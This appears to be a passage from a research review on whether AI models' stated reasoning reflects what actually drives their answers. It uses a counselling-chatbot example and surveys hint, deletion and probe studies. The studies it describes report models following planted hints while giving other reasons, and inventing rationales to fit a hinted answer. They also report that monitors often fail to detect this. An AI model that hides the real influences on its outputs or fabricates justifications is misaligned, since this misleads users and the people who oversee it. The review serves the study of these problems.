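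A reasoning model may also repeat an idea after it has been deleted. If the sentence about the smoker's break is removed, the model may write it again two sentences later, and the deletion will then seem to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues count how many times they must regenerate the text before an idea no longer reappears, and measure the idea's effect only in the versions where it never returns.

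### Hints that the step never mentions

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out influences on its answer. They gave models example questions that nudged them towards a particular answer, and found cases where the model followed the nudge but gave another explanation. Later versions of the test often add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Researchers count how often the model switches to the suggested answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

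In a counselling version of this test, a researcher could add a note to the chatbot's instructions that the clinic has a surplus of nicotine gum. If the chatbot then recommends gum more often, but gives only the man's readiness for practical help as its reason, its stated steps have left out a real influence.

However, a step can be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava argue that no short text could list everything that affects a model's output, and that a hint may act through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They separate two routes. Let *d_h* be the dialogue with the note added, and *z_h* the step that the model writes after reading it. The direct effect of the note on recommending gum is

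p(gum | d_h, z) − p(gum | d, z),

and the indirect effect, which passes through the step, is

p(gum | d, z_h) − p(gum | d, z).

Suppose the model recommends gum 10% of the time with the old step and no note, 25% with the old step and the note, and 40% with the new step and no note. The direct effect is 15 points and the indirect effect is 30, so more of the note's influence passes through the step than bypasses it. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects with the professor hint in all three small models and on all three question sets in their main experiment.

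This is a good argument that the step is a cause of the reply, but it is little help to the supervisor, who still doesn't learn about the surplus gum. The same objection applies to the finding that models are more likely to mention the hint when they get more attempts. With 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. But the supervisor reads only one step, and a model with just a 10% chance of mentioning him on each attempt would still mention him at least once in 16 independent attempts 81% of the time.

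Deciding what counts as a mention is also difficult. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to identify mentions. When they checked its results by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it had found only 31% of the real ones. They reached the same conclusions when they analysed only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, but mentions of a counselling hint would be harder to identify. "He is ready for practical help" could allude to the gum or be an honest assessment of the man.

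An unmentioned hint may also influence the reply through many sentences of the reasoning rather than one. Macar and colleagues took reasoning influenced by a hint and added longer and longer portions of it to a prompt without the hint. The answer the hint suggested usually became more likely gradually, as many slightly slanted sentences added up. Deleting any one of these sentences might therefore barely change the reply.

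### Changing a fact about the client

Another approach is to change details about the client. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

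For each fact in the question, the method measures the fact's actual effect, which is how far the distribution of answers moves when the fact changes. It also measures how often the model's explanations cite the fact as a reason. By this definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that the two numbers correlate. The table shows a possible result for the smoker, again with invented figures.

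| Fact about the client | Shift in replies when it changes | Steps that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The cigarette is his only break | 0.40 | 90% |
| He worries about his health | 0.05 | 60% |
| He is a man | 0.25 | 0% |

The correlation is only 0.25. The individual rows are more useful than this score because they show that the steps are right about the break, overstate the role of his health and understate the role of his sex. A correlation based on so few facts per question is also unreliable, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across all the questions.

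The method assumes that researchers can change one fact and leave the rest alone. This is reasonable for a short exam question but much less so for a conversation. If the man smoked with friends instead of on his break, he would have said different things from the start, and so would the counsellor. Editing only his last message could make the dialogue contradict itself, and the model might react to the contradiction.

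### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier used to detect a particular piece of information in them, such as whether the client is afraid of losing his break. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. But if the model has already processed the step, the probe may only be detecting information stated in it.

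In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that look for security flaws in computer code. Their probes could tell quite accurately whether the reasoning contained each of three analytical steps. But a classifier that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes had not shown that the steps reflected the computation behind the answer.

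The researchers then suppressed the pattern that one probe had found and let the model generate new text. Suppressing the pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. It also removed the corresponding step from the reasoning in 13 of the 27 cases where that step had appeared. The result is suggestive, but the difference in verdicts is of borderline significance (p = 0.051).

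For counselling, it might be more informative to probe a model after it has read the dialogue but before it has written anything. If a probe could already predict that the model would plan an open question, the reasons the model then wrote would look more like a justification. Probing requires access to the model's internals, so researchers outside OpenAI could do it for a system that uses Llama but not for one that uses GPT-4o.

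### Is a two-stage design faithful by construction?

A plan may seem faithful by design when one model writes it and another carries it out. *EmoTrace* (2026) describes a psychological support system that works like this. One module analyses the person's emotions and plans an intervention, and a second turns the plan into a reply. *EmoTrace* states that the second module "strictly adheres" to the plan and does no further analysis, and that this ensures the plan and reply are consistent.

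Some systems come close to guaranteeing that the stated step produced the reply. Lanham and colleagues mention a design in which a language model writes a short computer program and an ordinary interpreter gets the answer by running that program alone. In MindfulMI, however, the reply writer receives the dialogue as well as MIThinker's thought. It is instructed to follow the thought, but nothing enforces this. GPT-4 broke a similar instruction by asking an open question instead of a closed one.

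The evidence suggests that the thought has a large effect on the reply. GPT-4o matched the real counsellor's strategy far more often with a reverse-engineered thought than with none. The dialogue was the same in both conditions, so this amounts to a deletion test. Yang and colleagues also report that a score for shared phrasing with the counsellor's reply rose from 4.3 to 30.7. But the reverse-engineered thoughts contain hints about the reply and may be unusually easy to follow. The lower match with MIThinker's own thoughts doesn't show how often GPT-4o followed them, because a thought may have contained a different strategy from the counsellor's. Comparing each reply with the strategy named in its own thought would show how often GPT-4o followed it.

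A designer could make the reply depend on the thought by hiding the dialogue from the model that writes the reply, so that the thought is its only source of information about the smoker. The reply could then repeat the smoker's words only if the thought quoted them.

Even if MIThinker's replies always followed its thoughts, that would show only that the thoughts produced the replies, not that the reasons in the thoughts produced the strategies. MIThinker might plan a reflection because reflections usually follow sustain talk in its training data, and write "he is sad about losing his break" because sentences like that usually appear with reflections. To test this, a researcher could change "sad" to "angry" partway through the thought, let MIThinker finish it, and see whether it still plans a reflection.

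The way these models are trained gives some reason to doubt that their stated steps produce their replies. To create training examples, Zhu and colleagues showed a language model the supporter's final reply with its strategy labels, and asked how the supporter had arrived at it. They instructed the model to copy the labels exactly and link each one to specific parts of the reply. The resulting chain of reasoning will fit the reply whatever the supporter was thinking. Yang and colleagues' filter does favour thoughts that influence the reply, but neither it nor MIThinker's reasonableness reward checks whether the stated motive led to the chosen strategy, so both allow a plausible motive that had no effect.

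A defender of these systems could answer that a thought that controls the output is useful whatever its origin. If the reply writer reliably follows the thought, a supervisor can read the thought to anticipate the reply, block it, or edit it. For example, she can replace MIThinker's planned reflection with a question without knowing why the reflection was planned.

This is a good argument for the plan, but it applies to the account of the client only if that account also affects the output. If changing "sad" to "angry" changes neither the strategy nor the reply, the supervisor gains nothing by correcting the emotion and might wrongly believe she has fixed something. She would also wrongly expect the system to treat other smokers differently if they were angry.

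### Why open-ended replies are harder to test

On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can often read the probability of each option directly from the model and see whether the answer has changed. A counselling reply has no fixed set of options, and wording is a poor guide to how similar two replies are. For example, changing "you could stop" to "you should stop" replaces only one word, but the difference matters a great deal in motivational interviewing.

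Researchers can sort replies by strategy, as in the invented table for writers A and B, but labelling errors make the differences look smaller. If a labeller were right 70% of the time on each of two types of reply, roughly the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' software, a true difference of 60 percentage points would appear as 24. A weak effect of the step could go undetected.

Another test is whether an explanation helps people predict how the model will reply to new inputs. If the stated step says that the chatbot reflects first because the man values his break, a reader should expect it to reflect first with another smoker who values his break. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested GPT-4 Turbo this way on news summaries and on patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website. They split each explanation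 into small claims, wrote new inputs to which those claims should apply, and had people check whether the new outputs contained the expected content. With chain-of-thought explanations, the expected content appeared 81% of the time for news summaries and 51% for medical suggestions.

The medical figure is less certain than it looks because the software split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news, and only 52 of the 90 new medical questions were close enough to the original explanation to use. However, the score rose to 100% when the model could see its earlier explanation while answering, so the scoring can detect consistency. Medical advice is also closer to counselling than news summaries are, because small details about the person can properly change the answer. But the test measures whether an explanation generalises, and a step could cause one reply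 without reliably predicting the next.

### Do the tests recognise a faithful explanation?

Researchers usually can't check whether these tests are right, because they don't know a model's real reasons. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models so that they would know the reasons. They might edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should then say she isn't a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" would be a faithful explanation only from the first copy.

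A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the proportion of pairs in which it does so the test's diagnosticity:

D = P(score of faithful explanation > score of unfaithful explanation).

All seven tests examined, including the four from Lanham and colleagues, often failed to beat the score of 0.5 expected from guessing. The tasks were fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Tests that measured how far the answer's probability moved did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed. This is a reason to compare distributions of counselling replies rather than single replies.

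These results come from two fairly small models. The researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves, and in the main experiments they edited the models by putting the false fact in the prompt. If an edit didn't work, the explanation they counted as faithful might not have been. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues more broadly that known-answer checks like these are tied to particular tasks and may not generalise to others. How well a test does on Rihanna's occupation may therefore not predict how well it would do on a smoker's motives.

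Developers could build a counselling version by training one model to reflect whenever a client mentions a break, and another to reflect whenever a client says "should". Both would reflect what our smoker said, and a good test would have to show which reason belonged to which model.

There are other signs that the tests measure different things. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models and finds that the one that was more faithful by an outside criterion scored lower on a measure of how far answers shift when the reasoning is removed. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) sets out a way to train a model to do well on one measure and then score it on the rest, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to others.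 A developer who calls a counselling model "faithful" on the strength of one test therefore has little evidence for that claim.

### A faithful step can still be hard to check

If the smoker's chatbot writes, "The gum is safe with his other medicines, so I'll recommend it", and then recommends the gum because of that sentence, the step is faithful. But a reader who doesn't know about drug interactions won't notice if the sentence is wrong. Li and colleagues call the ability to detect such problems monitorability, and argue that researchers need evidence for it separate from evidence of faithfulness.

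Their code-security study gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and asked it to label each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the main model they studied, the jury was right 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human experts with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but possible.

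The reverse happened in a second study. A monitor correctly identified when an authority's suggestion had changed a model's answer, although seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model had failed. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. In counselling, a step that had no effect on the reply can still be worth reading. If it mentions children the smoker never brought up, the supervisor learns that the model has got something about him wrong, even if this reply is fine.

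## What have tests of stated reasoning found?

Researchers have mostly tested stated reasoning on multiple-choice questions, which in medicine come from exams. The general studies closest to persuasion test whether a model's stated reasoning mentions the influence of an expert's opinion or a user's preferences when the model follows them. None of these studies used a counselling conversation, or any other dialogue meant to change someone's health habits, so we can only infer how their findings apply to our smoker's chatbot. Even exam results may not carry over to clinics. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that a leading model's accuracy on exam questions only weakly predicts its accuracy on real cases.

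### Removing the evidence a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the only clinical study of this kind that Jiang and colleagues identified. The researchers gave 100 questions from MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam, to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again.

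| Model | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy, one quotation removed | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 78% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 11% |

(For Claude, the paper's text gives a fall in accuracy of one point instead of eight, but its other figures fit eight.)

Afolabi and colleagues take the small number of changed answers as a sign that the steps often did not drive the answers, but they removed evidence from the question, not steps from the reasoning. In their example, a baby boy has repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and an unusual blood smear. The model's first step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections". With those words blanked out, the question still includes his several hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the hair and blood smear point to the same rare disease. An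 unchanged answer therefore shows only that the model could reach it without one phrase. The model may still have used the infections, and writing the step may still have affected the answer.

The same problem would arise with our smoker. If he says that the cigarette is his only break and later that he never gets a minute to himself, deleting the first remark may change nothing, even if the model plans a reflection because he needs a break.

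In Afolabi and colleagues' tests, removals lowered accuracy for all three models, as one would expect if the quoted evidence was of some use. They also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, which would suggest that some steps were misleading, but this holds only when the rates are calculated separately for wrong and right answers. When ChatGPT's original answer was wrong, 31% of removals corrected it, and when it was right, 5% made it wrong. Because ChatGPT had answered only 8 questions wrongly and 92 correctly, the removals gained the equivalent of about 2.5 questions and lost about 4.6.

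### Hints in medical questions

The second main experiment gives clearer evidence of unfaithfulness. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question and compared the models' answers with and without it.

| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
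| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Following such a hint can be reasonable, since a flat statement of the correct answer looks like an answer key. But it is worrying that ChatGPT and Gemini gave medical reasons for answers they mostly would not have chosen without the hint. Claude never mentioned correct hints. It mentioned wrong ones more often than the other two models did, but followed them just as often whether or not it mentioned them.

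The true rates of acknowledgement may be somewhat higher, because the models had only two to four sentences for their explanations and the software counted only certain phrases containing the word "hint". It would have missed an acknowledgement such as "the answer provided is B".

In a third experiment, the researchers gave the three models three worked examples each, in which the correct answer was always option B. This pattern had misled older models, but these models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. So a model that does badly on one test won't necessarily do badly on all of them, and a counselling model could disclose some influences but not others.

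### What physicians and laypeople thought

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' replies to 30 health questions from the online forum Reddit. Each person rated every reply from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Potential harm (physicians) | Trustworthiness (laypeople) | Ease of understanding (laypeople) |
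|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 1.69 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.65 | 3.24 | 2.03 | 3.91 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 2.04 | 3.83 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences between the models. Laypeople ranked the models in the same order by trust, but with much smaller differences between them. They also found the most complete replies the hardest to understand.

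The researchers then checked whether laypeople placed more trust in the replies that physicians rated as more accurate. They did for Gemini (a correlation of 0.47), but trust had little or no link with accuracy for ChatGPT (0.03) and Claude (0.12). Trust also rose with the physicians' ratings of logical consistency for ChatGPT (0.50) and Gemini (0.45), but hardly at all for Claude (0.11). Laypeople may therefore trust a logically consistent reply from ChatGPT even if it isn't especially accurate. But each correlation is based on 30 replies, and with 45 correlations in all, a couple would look significant by chance.

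The physicians' ratings measure plausibility and quality, although the paper describes them as measures of faithfulness. The models wrote short answers, so the physicians had no separate reasoning to check.

### Changing the patient without changing the reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited facts about the patient in four sets of medical questions and checked whether the reasoning of 14 models changed to match. Some edits reversed a finding, so that "reports fever" became "does not report fever". Others swapped "mild" for "severe" or changed the patient's age or sex.

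In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to name the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness, the model's reasoning was still about the acute form and its answer was the same drug.

Xu and colleagues could read the reasoning of 11 of the models. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning didn't mention the edited fact and the answer stayed the same. They call this share the chain-decoupling rate and treat it as their main measure of unfaithfulness. Using a language model to judge mentions by meaning instead of exact words gave a similar figure, 74.3%.

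However, two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them. If an edit doesn't change the answer, a sensible explanation may leave it out. A doctor who recognises a broken wrist doesn't usually explain that the patient's age is irrelevant. The mountain sickness example is an error because the reasoning describes the wrong illness, but the 72.9% also includes cases where the model may have reasonably ignored a detail. A more informative figure would cover only facts that the model's original reasoning had relied on.

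The answer changed without any mention of the edit in the reasoning in about 17% of all cases, and with a mention in only 2.9%. Many of the unmentioned changes may be due to sensitivity to wording rather than a hidden influence, because the models changed their answers almost as often after harmless edits.

Xu and colleagues ran two further tests:

- **Corrupting the reasoning.** They cut it short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a key word or added filler, then let the model continue. Accuracy typically didn't change, and for 11 of the 14 models it moved by no more than 1.6 percentage points.
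- **Leaving the reasoning out.** Nine open models did about as well when they answered directly, with a median difference of 0.4 points in favour of the direct answer.

These results are good evidence that the models didn't need the written reasoning to answer exam questions. But the models could still see the question after the researchers corrupted the reasoning, so they could have solved it from scratch. A written plan can also affect the reply more in counselling, where there is seldom one right reply, and MindfulMI's written thoughts did seem to affect its replies.

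Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative" instead of unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't drive the answer, although it may still describe the process correctly or help a reader check the result. Most of the 11 models whose reasoning they could read are small and fairly old. Two trained to reason at length had rates of 51% and 80%, so extra reasoning didn't reliably solve the problem.

### Are correct answers explained less faithfully?

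A third medical study reached a stranger conclusion. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, which each listed three to five clinical concepts behind their answer. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. A model's score is the share of its concepts whose removal changed the answer:

faithfulness score = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts).

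The average score was 0.233, so fewer than a quarter of the concepts passed the test. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest score (0.13) and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 the highest (0.33). Among the types of concept, symptoms passed least often (19%) and anatomical findings most often (32%).

The score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

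A simpler explanation is that a model's uncertain answers change easily and are more often wrong. A model that picked one of the five options at random every time would change its answer in 80% of cases, whatever the researchers removed. It would therefore score 0.80 for faithfulness, far above any of the real models. The study's other results fit this explanation. Scores were lower on questions where a model gave the same answer across runs (a correlation of −0.47) and higher on hard questions than on easy ones.

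A fairer measure would subtract how often the answer changes when nothing has been removed. Bolla and colleagues asked each unaltered question ten times, so they could have estimated this rate. Afolabi and colleagues' removal results need the same correction. For now, the finding gives reason not to treat a correct answer as proof of faithful reasoning, but it doesn't show that correct answers come with worse explanations.

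In the paper's worked example, the researchers ask a model about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and three of the model's five concepts pass the test. Two of these, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's own conclusions and don't appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against trusting an answer because several models agree on it. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. Yet when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from wording, such as "cardiac anomalies" in one list and "heart defects" in another.

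### Experts and earlier answers

The chatbot's next reply could change if our smoker writes that his doctor strongly recommends nicotine patches, or if its notes show that it recommended them last week. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested similar hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The 498 questions came from general knowledge and graduate science tests, and each hint pointed to a wrong answer.

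Models changed their answers to match a written hint in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning in each case presented the hint as a reason for the answer. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

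DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 74.8% of the time in Young's test, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' 2025 test. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model and the judging criteria may also have changed. In both tests, DeepSeek-R1 left out a real influence in at least a quarter of cases.

The type of hint also mattered. The table's second column shows strict verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4. The third shows results from a looser method, which searched for telltale phrases and then used three other models to judge the remaining cases.

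| Hint | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's hidden data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

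(The quotations paraphrase the hints.)

By the strict standard, the models acknowledged the two hints that involve social pressure least often. This would be a concern for counselling, where most influences are social. But *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a companion study, shows that the result for the professor hint depends heavily on the judge. The looser method counted the models as acknowledging the professor in 883 cases where the strict judge did not, and the reverse happened only twice. After allowing for chance, the two methods barely agreed.

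Most of this disagreement is about what counts as acknowledgement. Suppose a model writes, "The professor thinks it's C. Let me work through the options", then reasons its way to C without mentioning the professor again. Its reasoning mentions the hint but doesn't include a statement that the model relied on it. A supervisor reading a counselling step would want such a statement, because "his doctor recommends patches" doesn't show whether the recommendation decided the reply. A mention alone would still help her see what to check.

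The low rate for the model's supposed earlier answer is more robust, since this hint ranks last by the strict standard and second to last by the looser one. This result may also be more relevant to chatbots that remember previous sessions. Comparisons between models are less reliable. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, came first by the looser standard and seventh by the strict one.

### Reasons that never reach the answer

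Users often see only a reasoning model's answer, not the thinking before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the thinking with the answer in 10,506 cases from the same experiment, using a short list of keywords for each hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

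Someone who reads only the answer would miss the hint in more than half the cases. The share found only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Much of this gap may be harmless. The models were prompted to select exactly one answer, and many gave only a letter, with no reasons at all. The keywords are also crude. Those for the hint about an earlier answer include "consistent", which could easily appear for other reasons in several thousand words of thinking.

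In a medical example, DeepSeek-R1 was given a question about the effects of diabetes in patients with urinary catheters. The hint pointed to a wrong option, that diabetes makes catheters less likely to become encrusted. The model's thinking included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported a different option. Its visible answer instead gave the hinted option, on the grounds that diabetes dilutes the urine, so fewer minerals collect on the catheter. This reason appeared nowhere in its thinking. A patient would have read a confident explanation that was apparently made up to fit the hint.

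In this study, models acknowledged the professor hint more openly than any other. The keywords appeared in both texts in 58.8% of cases and in neither text in only 2.4%. This fits the looser method's result and conflicts with the strict judge's, because a keyword search, like the looser method, counts any mention.

A counselling reply of two or three sentences will normally leave out the reasons for choosing it, and that isn't deceptive. The catheter example becomes relevant if the smoker asks why the chatbot suggested patches. The chatbot's explanation would be new text, and it might contain reasons that don't appear in the original step.

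### Tailoring a reply to what someone seems to want

Clients more often reveal what they want indirectly than through cues as blunt as a professor's opinion or an answer key. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether reasoning models state that they have adapted an answer to a person's preferences. In one scenario, the model gives its view on a county board's vote to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. Other cues concern ethics, equality, scepticism and expertise.

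The researchers gave the model either a direct summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which it had to infer the preference. They put this cue either in the user's message or in the results of a tool that the model had apparently used to look something up.

For answers that matched the preference, they then measured how often the reasoning included a stated decision to adapt to it. All 15 models did this less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool than in a user message. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

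Across the four combinations, 43% to 58% of answers matched the user's preference, but some may have matched by coincidence, because a model that ignored the cue would still sometimes take the user's side. If models pay less attention to cues from tools, more of those matches will be coincidental, and reasoning that doesn't mention the cue will be accurate in those cases. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the same model took no firm side without the cue, but they couldn't remove it completely.

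Asking the models to be more open had mixed effects. One instruction was to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in unstated tailoring between user messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning made little difference.

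The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailoring in eight of the models. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would rate the tailored one higher about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer raised this by only one or two percentage points for cues in the user's message, and made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

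These results bear on counselling more directly than those from exams, because adapting to the client is central to counselling and many designs require the intermediate step to name a motive. The match is not exact, since a smoker rarely summarises his motives neatly and a chatbot such as PsyProbe also draws on a record of earlier turns. But a model with a "desire" slot to fill in will write something there, and it may write a standard motive, such as health, while the reply responds to something else the smoker implied.

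### Can training make the reasoning more faithful?

Anthropic trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding tasks to make it rely on its reasoning, hoping it would then mention hints more often. According to Young's *Lie to Me*, the improvement was modest and levelled off.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward faithfulness directly. As in Limpijankit and colleagues' test, a good explanation is one that helps to predict the model's answers to new inputs. A second model, the simulator, makes the predictions. It sees the original question *x*, the reasoning *r* and the answer *y*, and predicts the model's answer to an edited question *x′*. The reasoning scores

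F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise,

where *g* is the simulator's prediction and *y′* is the answer that the model actually gives to the edited question.

Suppose the chatbot recommends gum when its instructions mention the clinic's surplus, as in the earlier example, and patches when they don't. If the chatbot wrote in its original step only that the man was ready for practical help, the simulator would probably predict gum again, and the step would score 0. The step would score 1 if the chatbot had written that it chose gum because of the surplus, since the simulator could then predict the switch to patches.

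When a piece of reasoning fails the simulator's test, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that it mentions the influence and passes. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely. Hase and Potts found this about five times as efficient as waiting for the model to produce faithful reasoning by itself. The training teaches the model to report the influence, not to resist it. It also penalises the model for saying that a hint affected its answer when it didn't.

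To measure both kinds of error, the researchers used the score

√(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly cleared).

If a monitor that reads the reasoning detects 64% of real influences and correctly reports no influence in 81% of the other cases, it would score √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. A monitor that never reports an influence would score 0, even if influences are rare.

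Training raised this score by 35 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers kept six types of hint out of training to test whether the openness would carry over to new types. The method also worked better than simpler approaches, such as describing the test to the model or asking it to reason for longer. Larger models were no more faithful before training, but they gained more from it.

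The gain in the simulator's accuracy was much smaller, at only 2 points, when the edited questions contained no planted hint. These edits might ask for the least likely answer instead of the most likely, or ask about a different mineral. Counselling is closer to this case. Developers can train a chatbot to report a gum surplus because they know to look for it, but most of what shapes a reply is scattered through the conversation.

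The openness also did not extend from hints that favour an answer to hints that argue against one. This could be a serious limit in counselling, because clients often give reasons against a suggestion. If the smoker mentions that gum did nothing for his brother, the chatbot might drop gum without recording why. A supervisor would see the plan for patches but not the remark that led to it, so she couldn't ask whether the brother had used the gum correctly.

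Hase and Potts used questions with two possible answers, so each of the simulator's predictions was either right or wrong. In a counselling version of the test, the simulator would have to predict something broader, such as whether the next reply will be a reflection, and the software's errors in labelling replies would affect the scores.

A more recent project suggests that training could work for more than planted hints. Anthropic's alignment researchers looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary use, edited the prompts to find its cause, and trained models to predict the effects of such edits. The skill carried over to settings outside the training data. A developer could ask a counselling model trained this way whether it would still plan a reflection if the smoker sounded angry instead of sad, then edit the smoker's message to check the prediction.

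## Does visible reasoning make laypeople trust advice more, and rightly?

People who read an AI's reasons before deciding whether to take its advice can't run any of these tests, so they can only judge whether the reasons sound right. Two experiments on skin disease give the most detailed picture of what laypeople and physicians do in this position. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported them as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published them in August 2026.

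### Judging moles with an AI's help

In the first experiment, 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Beforehand, they learned the usual warning signs, such as an irregular border. An AI model also diagnosed every photograph, and the researchers picked them so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the AI's diagnosis in one of four forms:

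- **Bare prediction:** the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it.
- **Heat map:** the photograph with the areas that contributed most to the diagnosis highlighted.
- **Similar images:** three other photographs with the same diagnosis.
- **Written reasons:** a short list of reasons in plain language, written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each form in percentage points.

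| Form | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons produced both the largest rise and the largest fall, which suggests that they made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when it was wrong. Neither the rise (p = 0.18) nor the fall (p = 0.11) was significantly larger than with the bare prediction, but the gap between the two was significantly wider, by 11.3 points (p = 0.03).

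The falls are larger than the rises partly because people's starting accuracy left more room to fall than to rise. If they were about 70% accurate on both kinds of photograph, a correct AI could add at most 30 points and a wrong one could take away up to 70. So the table doesn't show that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice.

Whether written reasons help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right a fraction *a* of the time, the expected change in accuracy with written reasons is

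13.4*a* − 21.1(1 − *a*),

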